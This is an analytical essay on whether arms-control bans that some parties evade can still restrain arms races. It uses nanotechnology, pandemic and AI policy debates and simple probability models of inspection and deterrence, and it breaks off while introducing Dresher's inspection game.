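# Arms-Control Verification and Imperfect Bans: Can a Treaty That Some Will Evade Still Restrain an Arms Race?

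## What verification is, and where the "99.99%" objection comes from

In arms control, states agree to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. Verification is meant to make up for the lack of trust between them. Each state must judge whether the others are keeping their promises, usually without being free to inspect wherever it likes. Some treaties rely on each side's own satellites and sensors. Others, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members, create an international inspectorate that visits declared factories and can also make unexpected visits elsewhere when a member raises a suspicion. No treaty has had a way to catch every violation. Some people have long argued that this gap is fatal to bans on the most dangerous technologies, because only the states that cheat would have the weapon.

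### From declaration to response

Most inspection systems start with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists how many restricted items it has, where they are and their technical features, as of a fixed date. Caughley, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a 2016 survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats these declarations as the starting point from which the parties measure all later progress.

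The next step is monitoring, which means collecting information about what a party is doing. Much of this information comes from "national technical means", the treaty phrase for a state's own satellites, seismographs and other remote sensors. Foreign or international inspectors also visit factories and other sites in person, and some equipment stays in place after they leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, runs tamper-proof cameras inside many of the plants it monitors.

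Allan Krass's *Verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a government gets from raw data, which settles very little by itself, to a response. Technicians first make the data usable, for example by converting the infrared image of a missile's exhaust into figures for speed and altitude. Specialists then analyse the figures and try to decide whether they indicate a violation. One source is seldom enough, so they consult others, and they can also ask the state concerned for an explanation, which Krass thinks governments do far too rarely. Officials then weigh how much the event matters, and the government chooses a response. Politics counts for more at each step. Krass observes that people can usually agree on what the evidence shows but have much more trouble agreeing on what it means. A government also has several audiences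 at home, so evidence that satisfies an American president may not satisfy the Senate.

One of Krass's examples shows how monitoring, verification and enforcement differ. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed each side to modify an existing intercontinental missile but not to raise its throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry towards a target) by more than 5%. Suppose the Soviet Union tests a modified missile. American sensors record the flight, which is monitoring. Analysts then estimate the throw-weight from the recordings and judge whether it broke the limit, which is verification. Krass supposes that their methods can establish a 5% change with only about 50% confidence, so their verdict should be "perhaps". Enforcement is how Washington responds to that verdict, and better sensors would not make that choice easier, though they would make the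 verdict more certain. Washington could raise the test privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for such disputes. It could also make a public accusation, retaliate, or leave the treaty. Or it could do nothing and hope the problem goes away, possibly to protect an intelligence source.

The missile might also be legal. A false alarm is an indication of cheating where there is none, and anyone who designs a monitoring system has to decide how many to accept. Krass gives the example of eavesdroppers who pick out messages by key words. If their list is short and specific, they waste little time on chatter but miss important messages that use other words, while a longer list catches more messages than they can handle. No list solves both problems. States can reduce false alarms by warning one another in advance. In 1975 the countries of the Conference on Security and Co-operation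 in Europe agreed to announce any military manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an attack.

Violations also differ in how much they matter. Arms controllers speak of a militarily significant violation when the cheating is on a scale that would change the balance of power if the other side left it unanswered. A few extra missiles on top of several thousand would probably not qualify. The related fear is breakout, a rapid move, open or secret, from compliance to possession of the banned capability. Caughley quotes the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat on two attitudes to all this. Most people, Goldblat thought, accept that detection will always have a limit and want that limit low enough for the undetected breaches to be negligible. Others regard any breach as intolerable, whatever its size, and insist on total verifiability. (A similar disagreement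 had run through Washington's Cold War quarrel over two official standards, "adequate" and "effective" verification.)

Caughley expects the stricter attitude to win if the world ever tries to eliminate nuclear weapons completely. A few hidden warheads would be a nuisance while other states had thousands, but they could be decisive once everyone else had destroyed theirs, because the state hiding them could threaten to use them against whoever tried to punish it. He adds that much may depend on whether the cheating state is large or small.

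### Why nobody can prove that a ban holds

Verifying a ban on missiles is very different from verifying a limit of a hundred. Under a limit, much of an inspector's work is counting what the state has declared. Under a ban, there may be nothing to count, and inspectors have to check the claim that there are no missiles anywhere in the country. Finding one hidden missile would disprove that claim, but inspectors can't prove it however many empty rooms they search. The most they can truthfully report is that they looked in certain places, with certain instruments, and found nothing.

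How much a search that finds nothing is worth as evidence depends partly on the instruments. Each has a detection limit, a size or strength below which it cannot distinguish a signal from no signal. A network of seismographs may detect every underground explosion above a certain yield but miss a smaller one, and its record then looks the same as on a day with no explosion.

Detection also depends on coverage. High-resolution satellites photograph only what their operators select, according to SIPRI's study, and operators choose places that already interest them. Inspectors on the ground get to know the declared sites very well, so a competent violator has good reason to work elsewhere. Many treaty designers have therefore wanted challenge inspections, the right to demand a visit to any location in another member's territory. These reduce the unsearched area, but someone still has to suspect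 the right location before demanding a visit.

Inspectors can also stand in the right building and fail to recognise what they see. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with changes, enrich it for bombs, and a fermenter can grow a vaccine or a pathogen. The activity is often illegal because of its purpose, which a photograph can't show. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) gives the example of a $50 million contract for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop new uniforms for the US Army. The uniforms would block biological weapons and deflect bullets, which sounds defensive, but the institute's director also advertised the psychological effect on an enemy who met soldiers of apparently superhuman strength. Howard commented that an adversary might find it dangerous even to try to tell defence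 from offence in such a case.

So verification cannot provide proof, and states that sign treaties mostly know this. They hope it will deter cheating. Goldblat considered deterrence the main role of verification in every arms-control treaty, and verification can deter without being certain to catch anyone. John Carlson, an Australian safeguards official whom Caughley also cites, adds that inspecting declared facilities makes a forbidden project harder, because a violator can no longer use those facilities freely. Inspection also gives a falsely accused state some way to clear its name.

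All of this works by improving the odds. The nanotechnologists argued that better odds are not enough if a single violator succeeding once would be a catastrophe.

### Molecular nanotechnology and the 0.01%

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of placing molecules exactly where a designer wants them, cheaply enough to build objects of any size. It has little to do with the nanoparticles in sunscreen. K. Eric Drexler did the most to popularise the idea, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, was founded around it the same year.

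Expectations for molecular manufacturing were very high in 2000. In January of that year Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation that worked closely with Foresight, gave a talk called *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*. He described building materials with fifty times the tensile strength of titanium alloys, surgical tools small enough to repair single cells, and a computer the size of a sugar cube with more power than all the computers then in existence. People in the field whom he asked informally usually guessed that the technology would arrive between 2010 and 2020. It didn't, and *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, still classes it as a proposal, with little consensus about whether or when anyone could make it work.

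If molecular nanotechnology did work, it would make weapons as readily as anything else. Jacobstein quoted Admiral Jeremiah, a retired vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought in 1995 that its military uses could upset the balance of power even more radically than nuclear weapons had. The worst fears concerned replicators, machines that could copy themselves. In a passage that Howard quotes, Drexler wrote that devastating the Earth with bombs would take "masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes", while doing so with replicators would take only a single speck of ordinary elements. If he was right, inspectors would have no scarce material to track, and one small laboratory could do as much harm as a superpower.

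Twelve people, including Drexler and Jacobstein, met in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 to draft guidelines for the field. They modeled these on the recombinant DNA rules that the US National Institutes of Health had issued in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories continued to follow voluntarily. Most of the draft was about safe design. For instance, developers should not build replicators that could survive in a natural environment, and should make devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature. The group hoped for self-regulation, and Jacobstein worried in his talk that governments would see a risk and rush to regulate, but he did not argue that an imperfect ban is useless.

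In April 2000, while the participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication, *Wired* published an article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Howard reproduces Joy's argument at length. In the twentieth century, Joy argued, nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would put comparable destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals, because knowledge alone would be enough. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield, a sort of immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might turn on the biosphere it was supposed to protect. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous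 technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

This left the nanotechnologists having to explain why a ban wouldn't work. They invited Joy to a session on the guidelines that May, and he contributed an idea about compulsory insurance for developers. In June the Foresight Institute released version 3.7, the first public version, which contained the document's best-remembered sentence. The drafters conceded that a 100% effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but said that a 99.99% effective one "would result in development and deployment by the 0.01%" who evaded and ignored it. Drafts had circulated since 1999, so the timing alone doesn't show that Joy provoked the sentence, though it was certainly an answer to him.

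Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had helped to revise the guidelines, put the point more bluntly in an interview of 27 June 2000. He argued that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all", because responsible developers would obey a call to stop and leave the field to the 0.01% who ignored it (excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*). In their 2004 book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle split the argument into two premises: that attempts to block the research will fail, and that they will hold back defensive work by responsible groups more than they hold back anyone else.

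The argument came with a policy recommendation. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the press release for version 3.7, Merkle called for a vigorous research programme in democratic countries, partly to get ahead of secret work by undemocratic regimes. He was then at Zyvex, a company founded to develop the technology. People who wanted the technology built had an obvious reason to like an argument against banning it, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

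Some positions in the debate fell between a total ban and unrestricted development. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought development was inevitable but still supported giving up particular parts of it. In a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he cited Foresight's rule against devices that can replicate in nature as relinquishment "at the right level". Howard instead sketched two treaties, one to keep nanotechnology peaceful and one to prohibit it outright. He admitted that he did not know how inspectors would check compliance with the first without prying into commercial secrets.

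The famous sentence softened over time. By version 4, which Jacobstein presented at a Foresight Institute conference in September 2004, "would result" had become "could result", and the sentence covered the risks of only "certain forms" of nanotechnology rather than nanotechnology in general. The sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), kept the milder wording and added some history. Jacobstein wrote that states had violated the international ban on biological weapons on a massive scale "even before the ink was dry". He named no country, but the description fits the Soviet Union, which ran a large secret programme while belonging to the treaty. He also granted that international cooperation had been partly effective in limiting the development and use of nuclear weapons over several decades, but cautioned that their raw materials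 were hard to obtain.

The full passage is much less one-sided than its most quotable line. Jacobstein saw reasonable arguments on both sides of the treaty question and thought it wise to avoid an unnecessary arms race. He expected treaties to become easier to verify, at least where the verifiers had better technology than the states they were checking. But he warned that very strict rules might hold back only the countries that obeyed them, or drive research underground. The group as a whole did not endorse any particular treaty.

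A passage elsewhere in the same document, present since version 3.7, is in tension with the 0.01% argument. It discusses how authorities might one day enforce the guidelines, through measures such as random inspections and stiff penalties. The drafters accepted that enforcement would always be imperfect, but thought that unpredictable inspections with swift, predictable consequences might deter violators well enough to beat the alternatives. This is the usual argument for verification, though people quote the document against verification. The passage doesn't flatly contradict the 0.01% argument, because the drafters had laboratories and companies in mind more than rival governments.

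It is hard to dispute that some state or group might evade any ban, and no inspector could rule it out. Merkle went further and concluded that such a ban achieves nothing. Can a treaty that some will evade still restrain an arms race among the rest, and how much does it help if they can check on one another?

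## Does one violator defeat a ban?

Merkle got from "somebody will evade the ban" to "the ban achieves nothing" in a single sentence, which took some assumptions he didn't state. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Some state or group will try to evade any ban.
2. At least one of those that try will build the technology.
3. One success does all the harm that people wanted the ban to prevent.
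4. The states and companies that obeyed could have prevented or limited this harm if they had kept working.

If the first three claims are true, a ban at most gains some time, and if the fourth is also true, a ban is worse than no ban.

The safest of these claims is that somebody will try to cheat, though nobody knows even that for certain. Inspectors can never show that nobody is cheating, but that doesn't mean somebody is. Still, a government would be unwise to plan on universal honesty, so suppose somebody does try. Their chance of success depends a good deal on what the 99.99% measures.

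### What "99.99% effective" could mean

The Foresight guidelines refer to the 0.01% who evade without giving a unit, but the wording suggests a share of the parties. This makes little sense for states, since there are only about 200 of them and 0.01% of 200 is less than one. It works better for a technology that thousands of people could use. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to follow the simplest published protocols for assembling a virus. If 99.99% of them would never misuse those skills, three might. Whether that is a disaster depends on how much harm three people can do, which the percentage doesn't measure.

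The figure could also be the share of the work that stops. Suppose the world's laboratories would need one year to build the technology, and a ban stops 99.99% of their effort. If progress were proportional to effort, the remaining researchers would need 10,000 years. In practice it isn't proportional, because a small, talented team does more than its share and can read whatever the others published before they stopped. But the evaders would still be at a large disadvantage, which the guidelines' sentence leaves out.

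The figure could also be the chance that nobody develops the technology over some stated period. The famous sentence would then contradict itself, because a ban with a 99.99% chance of preventing the technology would almost never result in its development.

A simple model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that without a ban, attempts around the world would produce one success a year on average, at random times. A ban then stops a fraction *f* of the attempts, each independently of the others, so that successes arrive at an average rate of 1 − *f* a year. The chance of at least one success in *T* years is

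P = 1 − exp(−(1 − *f*) × *T*)

For a 99.99% ban over 50 years, (1 − *f*) × *T* is 0.005, and P is about 0.5%. For a 99% ban, P is about 39%, which is still far better than having no ban, when a success within 50 years is practically certain.

Now suppose that every country complies except one determined state with good laboratories, which on its own would succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of a success within 50 years is 1 − exp(−5), or about 99%. The ban only delays success, raising the average wait from one year to ten.

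| Who is still trying | Average successes per year | Chance of any success in 50 years | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no ban) | 1 | almost 100% | 1 year |
| 1% of independent attempts | 0.01 | 39% | 100 years |
| 0.01% of independent attempts | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 10,000 years |
| One determined state | 0.1 | 99% | 10 years |

This argument depends mostly on the assumption of independence. If a ban removes attempts more or less at random, whether the states behind them are capable or not, very little risk remains. But if the violator is a determined state, the ban has removed everyone except the party most likely to succeed, and better compliance by the others does not reduce the remaining risk.

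Governments signing a treaty would not know which of these situations they were in. If they put the chance that such a state exists at one in ten, and otherwise expect the 99.99% ban to work as in the table, the overall chance of a success in 50 years is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which the state exists, so they would gain much more by slowing or dissuading that state than by raising compliance among everyone else.

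The model also holds the rate of success constant, which overstates the ban's effect if the technology keeps getting easier. Esvelt cites an estimate that a typical advance from a leading biology laboratory has taken one year to spread to other laboratories, five to come within reach of undergraduates, and twelve or thirteen to reach high-school students. Suppose the rate of success under a 99.99% ban starts at 0.0001 a year but doubles every five years. The chance of a success within 50 years is then about 52%, compared with 0.5% at a constant rate. So the ban has to get stricter over time, or people have to use the early, safer years to prepare for the later ones.

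### One success or many

A single success does all the harm with some technologies but not with others. Threshold harm occurs in full once any one party succeeds, while cumulative harm grows with the number or size of the violations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives possible examples of both in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Do-it-yourself biology tools might let anyone with basic training kill millions of people, and one such person would be enough. A profitable new industrial process might do disastrous damage to the whole world as a side effect, and that damage would presumably grow with the number of factories using the process.

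If the harm is cumulative, the determined state matters much less. The model gives about 50 successes in 50 years without a ban. With a ban, the determined state alone would have about five, so the ban would prevent nine-tenths of the harm even though that state evaded it. If the harm has a threshold, five successes are as bad as 50, and the ban's only benefit is delay. But a threshold alone doesn't establish Merkle's conclusion, which also requires a capable, determined evader. If attempts are independent, a ban that stops 99.99% of them still cuts the risk from near certainty to half a percent.

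It isn't always obvious which kind of harm a technology would do. Replicators are the nanotechnologists' own example of a threshold, and the engineer Robert Freitas once estimated that they could eat the Earth's living matter in about a week. But according to James Hughes's summary in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), the same analysis found that runaway replicators would probably starve, burn themselves up, or grow slowly enough for people to take countermeasures. If that is right, the threshold depends partly on how well prepared everybody else is.

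Most military uses of nanotechnology look cumulative. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the physicist Jürgen Altmann urged governments to ban certain weapons before anyone deployed them, using limits that an inspector could mostly check by eye. He proposed outlawing self-contained sensors smaller than three to five centimetres, small arms that contain no metal, and nearly all mobile robots below a size limit somewhere between 20 and 50 centimetres. Altmann could accept a ban that some would evade, because a few illegal sensors are tolerable in a way that a few illegal plagues are not. He expected intelligence services to go on planting tiny sensors, but thought a ban could probably prevent armed forces from using them widely.

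He was less hopeful about a rule that a human must decide whenever a robot fires. Anyone could change the software quickly, and he thought checking compliance in advance was practically impossible. He still wanted the rule because, he pointed out, most of the laws of war work as standards for judging conduct afterwards.

### Who can build it without help

The 0.01% argument assumes that evaders can carry on alone whatever everyone else does. That may be true of a state with its own scientists and factories, but small groups usually depend on other people's work. Altmann thought terrorists and groups in failed states were unlikely to develop nanotechnology weapons on their own. He expected them to get weapons that advanced countries had developed and then exported or lost control of. If so, a treaty among the few capable states would also restrict those who never signed it.

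Esvelt makes a similar case about pandemics, where small groups are much more capable. As of 2022, he wrote, nobody had identified a virus that could credibly be expected to start a new pandemic. Fewer than a dozen powerful nations had funded research to find one, generally with good intentions. If one of those programmes succeeded and published the genome, thousands of people could assemble the virus. He therefore proposes something like a test-ban treaty for experiments that identify such viruses. It would bind a dozen governments, all of which he thinks can be deterred, and keep the information from thousands of extremists, some of whom can't be deterred. He also credits cooperation among many nations as the main reason no terrorist has obtained a nuclear bomb.

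I think this is the best reply to the objection about small groups, but it works only until the genome is public, because after that the ban can't keep the information from them. The ban also does little about a state that can do the research itself.

For such a state, the scale of the work matters most, because a project that needs a new power station is much harder to hide than one that needs a few rooms. Writers have disagreed about which kind of project AI is. Hughes thought in 2007 that the idea of a "facility" was completely irrelevant to AI research, which could go on anywhere. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a contest over chips, chip factories, talent and electricity, and mention a plan announced in 2025 to spend $500 billion on American AI infrastructure. They are firmly against AI treaties, but the industry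 they describe is much easier to see than the research Hughes had in mind. They argue that inspectors would learn little, since the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email. That is a good argument against trying to verify what AI is used for, but it counts against a limit on the amount of hardware only if a state could hide enough of it, which is an engineering question.

### What the delay is for

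A ban that fails after ten years can still help if the other parties use that time to build a defence. Suppose a good defence takes five years to build. With no ban and an average of one success a year, the chance that the defence is ready before the first success is exp(−5), or less than 1%. With a ban that only the determined state evades, at an average of one success every ten years, the chance is exp(−0.5), or about 61%, even though the same ban has a 99% chance of failing within 50 years. If the defence takes twenty years, the chance under the ban falls to about 14%, and if no defence is possible, the ban only delays the harm.

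Esvelt's proposals depend on this reasoning. He estimates that secure, universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. That would roughly match the table's 99% ban, which still has a 39% chance of failing within 50 years. He doesn't offer screening as a permanent solution, and he wants governments to use the time it would gain to work on sequencing that would detect any spreading pathogen, reliable respirators for essential workers, and germicidal lamps that he says can remove over 90% of airborne and surface pathogens in seconds.

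Defence looks less promising against nanotechnology weapons. Altmann listed possible countermeasures, from very fine filters to tiny guard robots, but found no sign that defence would have the upper hand. He valued delay instead because it would give the United States time to negotiate a binding treaty. The country was then spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology research as the rest of the world combined, so he thought it could hold back for a considerable time without facing a threat from anyone else. This argument works only for a country with a long lead, since a government whose rival is six months behind can't safely wait as long.

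The fourth premise, about those who obey, amounts to a claim that a ban would also stop defensive work. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, made this case. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, but thought governments would never give up whole technologies that could also cure diseases and produce energy. If they did, he argued, they would lose the research they needed against cheats, groups outside the treaty, and natural epidemics. A complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also delay vaccines against them.

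This is a strong objection to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge. It is a weaker objection to a ban on weapons that leaves defensive research legal, although a legal defence laboratory is also a good place to hide an illegal weapons project. One of Hughes's own examples supports both sides. The United States had given up biological weapons but kept the knowledge it needed for defence, while the Soviet Union kept its secret weapons programme. Yet Hughes also thought that America's large biomedical industry later gave it the capacity to respond to a biological attack.

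Hughes still wanted the technologies regulated. He proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Satellites might look for the heat of runaway nanotechnology, and an international authority might register every machine that prints DNA. He admitted that people could always deceive such systems, and that dangerous research could take place in very small facilities, which are far harder to find than a nuclear weapons plant. Regulators would therefore have the same trouble catching a determined evader as they would under the ban he rejected. Unlike a ban, regulation allows a legal industry that can work on defences, but he doubted that companies would do this work unprompted. The American government's Bioshield programme had offered billions of dollars for drugs and vaccines against biological weapons, but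 pharmaceutical firms mostly stayed away because they expected too little profit. Hughes wanted public money for the work, partly from a tax on the firms that profit from the risky technologies.

### Who is left when the law-abiding stop

A ban may also change who develops a technology first. Jacobstein raised this worry about nanotechnology in 2006, with China as his example, and twenty years later Dodge and Hochberg say much the same about AI. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China broke a treaty that American courts and institutions would make the United States obey. They also think China wants such a treaty because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They write as advocates and assert China's intention to cheat more than they demonstrate it, but the general worry is reasonable.

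Whether reckless evaders make a ban harmful depends on how likely they are to succeed, as an invented example shows. Suppose careful developers would reach the technology first nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of disaster when they do, and reckless ones would reach it first the rest of the time, with a 50% chance. Without a ban, the risk of disaster is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. If only the careful developers obey a ban, the risk becomes half the chance that a reckless developer succeeds, so the ban helps only if that chance is below 19%. The determined state has a 99% chance of success, so a ban that it evades makes the risk about five times higher. Even the ban that is 99% effective against independent attempts does harm if all the evaders are reckless, because its 39% chance of failure is above the 19% limit.

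These numbers hold only if careful developers stay careful in a race. In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Carl Shulman and Armstrong argued that competition would push states to accept obviously risky systems, and that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risks would be more likely to take the lead. If racing raised the careful developers' chance of disaster from 5% to 25%, the risk without a ban would be 27.5%, and a ban would reduce it as long as the reckless developers had less than a 55% chance of succeeding. It isn't obvious whether a ban favors people willing to break rules more strongly than a race favors people willing to cut corners.

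Dodge and Hochberg's own policy is also an imperfect ban. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and they describe how badly the existing controls leak. Singapore, for instance, charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the controls should be tighter, and that with good policies the West could keep its advantage for perhaps ten years. So they think it is worth delaying a rival even with rules that some people evade. Their real objection to a treaty is that it would also delay the United States. That is a serious objection for a government that mainly fears a Chinese lead, but it matters less to one that fears an accident by whoever gets there first, since such a government may want to slow both countries.

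### When punishment comes too late

Most arms-control treaties allow for some cheating because the other parties can respond after they discover it. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI might make such a response impossible. They were concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their successors, and progress speeds up enormously.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) recounts that critics of earlier proposals to regulate AI predicted failure because countries would compete, and that some of them pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong compared the two technologies more closely. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States even with spies inside the American project. If a state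 got a similar lead in AI and its systems then accelerated research, rivals a few months behind might be many generations behind in technology. The leader might even be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. A violator who reached this point in secret could withstand whatever sanctions followed.

This supplies the capable evader and the threshold on which Merkle's argument depends. It also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects success to put it beyond punishment has little to fear except discovery before it finishes. Shulman and Armstrong expected discovery to be difficult because AI research needed only skilled people and computers, and they thought verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring of both.

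Shulman and Armstrong still saw value in a treaty, because the stakes that make cheating attractive also make an agreement worth having. They argued that one more nuclear power is bearable because deterrence between nuclear states has been fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion would put every state at risk, from an accident or from domination by the winner, so states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. They also suggested that early AI systems might make enforcement easier, although they were thinking partly of a few powers using a decisive advantage to impose safety rules on the rest, which would not be a treaty between equals.

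An analysis of AI verification in War on the Rocks, an online journal of security affairs, likewise raises the question of whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, and warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Where that interest exists, slowing the evader also helps the inspectors. If the ban cuts a state off from foreign suppliers, published research and legal laboratories, and a one-year project takes ten years as a result, the state has to hide it for all ten, with more staff who might talk and more purchases to explain.

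## The mathematics of inspection and deterrence

Inspectors may not need to be certain of finding a secret project if the risk of discovery is high enough to deter a government from starting one. The risk required depends on what the government stands to gain.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose a country has *n* sites where it could hide a banned project. It uses *r* of them, and inspectors pick *k* sites at random to visit. Each hidden site has a chance of 1 − *k*/*n* of escaping a visit, so the chance that the inspectors find at least one is about

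P = 1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^*r*

This is exact for a single hidden site and close enough when *r* is a small share of *n*. For a country with 1,000 possible sites it gives these results:

| Hidden sites | Chance that 100 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | about 260 |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 30 |

Random sampling is good at catching large violations but poor at catching small ones. This is often acceptable for missiles, since a militarily significant number would take up many sites. It is much less acceptable for threshold harm, which a single site may be enough to cause.

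The violator also chooses how many sites to use. A single large site is hard to find by random visits but easier to see from a satellite. Splitting the work across several sites makes each one less visible but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses the same reasoning to ask how many visits would uncover at least one part of a hidden AI network.

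If inspectors fail to recognise half of the violations they see, even visiting all 1,000 sites will detect a lone violation only half the time. Their list of sites may also be wrong. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dresher (1962) warned that a violator might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample.

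The longer a hidden site operates, though, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they draw a fresh random sample of 100 sites every year, a single hidden site that operates for ten years has about a 65% chance of discovery, compared with 10% for one that needs only a year. This assumes that the inspectors are as good in the tenth year as they were in the first. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a never-ending race between methods of detection and methods of evasion, in which the lead can change hands.

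### How often an alarm is wrong

The sampling formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose that 1% of facilities are breaking the rules, and that an inspection raises an alarm at 95% of those and at 5% of the innocent ones. That sounds like a good test. But among 10,000 facilities there are 100 violators, which set off 95 alarms, and 9,900 innocent facilities, which set off 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or 16%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

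P(violation, given an alarm) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The test is much better at clearing compliant facilities. Only five of the 9,410 facilities that set off no alarm are violators, so passing an inspection lowers the probability that a facility is in violation from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

An alarm that is probably false can still be a good reason to look again. If inspectors repeat the test wherever it raised an alarm, and the errors are independent, a facility that fails twice is guilty about 78% of the time. The price is a small loss of sensitivity, because the two tests together catch 90% of violators instead of 95%. Independence is a lot to ask for, however. If some harmless process at a factory leaves the same chemical traces as a weapon, a second sample will contain them too. (Nuclear inspectors have a version of this problem, because ordinary measurement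 error can look like missing material.)

Inspectors can also require a stronger signal before they react, but then they miss more violations, just as Krass's eavesdroppers miss more when their list of key words is short. In the same SIPRI study, Krass argued that too much emphasis on guaranteed detection would overload a verification system with ambiguities and suspicions and destroy the confidence it was supposed to build.

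The best alarm threshold depends on what kind of partner a state faces. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) modelled a state that does not know whether its partner will violate the treaty, comply with it, or comply only under threat of detection. Weissenberger worked out where the state should set the threshold and when it is best not to verify at all. Not verifying could be best when the partner is almost certain to comply, because nearly every alarm would be false and each false alarm does some damage to the treaty.

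### When cheating stops paying

Now take the violator's side. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, loses L if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × G − *p* × L

This is negative, and a government that cares about the average will comply, when

*p* > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition, written in terms of the chance of escaping detection.

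If an extra missile is worth 1 to the cheating state and the penalty for being caught is 4, any detection probability above 20% is enough to deter cheating. In the country with 1,000 sites, inspectors could reach that level with just over 200 visits, even though they would miss a single hidden missile almost four times out of five.

With the penalty still at 4, a decisive technology requires far more inspection than the missile, even if the inspectors are equally competent. If the technology is worth 100, the detection probability has to exceed 96%, which means visiting more than 960 of the 1,000 sites. For a 20% detection probability to be enough again, the other parties would have to raise the penalty to 400.

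Bus and train companies rely on the same principle. If the fine for travelling without a ticket is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty makes dodging cost as much on average as paying. Avenhaus found that the figures for Munich roughly fitted this rule. Yet in 1997 the city's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Those passengers were less likely to be checked than everybody else, and a state that has learned inspectors' habits has the same advantage.

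G should also account for the chance that the project fails. If the decisive technology has only a one-in-ten chance of working, an undetected attempt is worth 10 on average, and the threshold falls from 96% to 71%. A treaty that cuts a violator off from suppliers and expert help therefore makes deterrence easier, even if the project is no easier to detect.

The condition also assumes that detection comes early enough to take the gain away. If the violator already has the weapon when it is caught, it loses L but keeps G, and the requirement becomes *p* > G/L. For the missile this is 25%, which inspectors might manage. For the decisive technology no probability of detection is high enough, because a violator that is certain to be caught still comes out 96 ahead. Shulman and Armstrong feared that an intelligence explosion would pose this problem. The official aim of nuclear safeguards, which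 Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) quote in *Inspection Games over Time*, is to deter "by the risk of early detection".

G and L are whatever the leaders of the cheating state believe them to be, so nobody can look them up. Leaders who expect an invasion may value a secret weapon far more than foreign analysts suppose. In a long rivalry, L may also include the future cooperation that the state forfeits.

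According to Avenhaus, some officials and political scientists have objected to this kind of analysis because it assumes that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Dresher's game

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but a state that can watch the inspectors come and go can wait for a safe moment to cheat. Dresher studied this problem in a 1962 memorandum. In his model, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side can cheat once and keeps count of the inspections.

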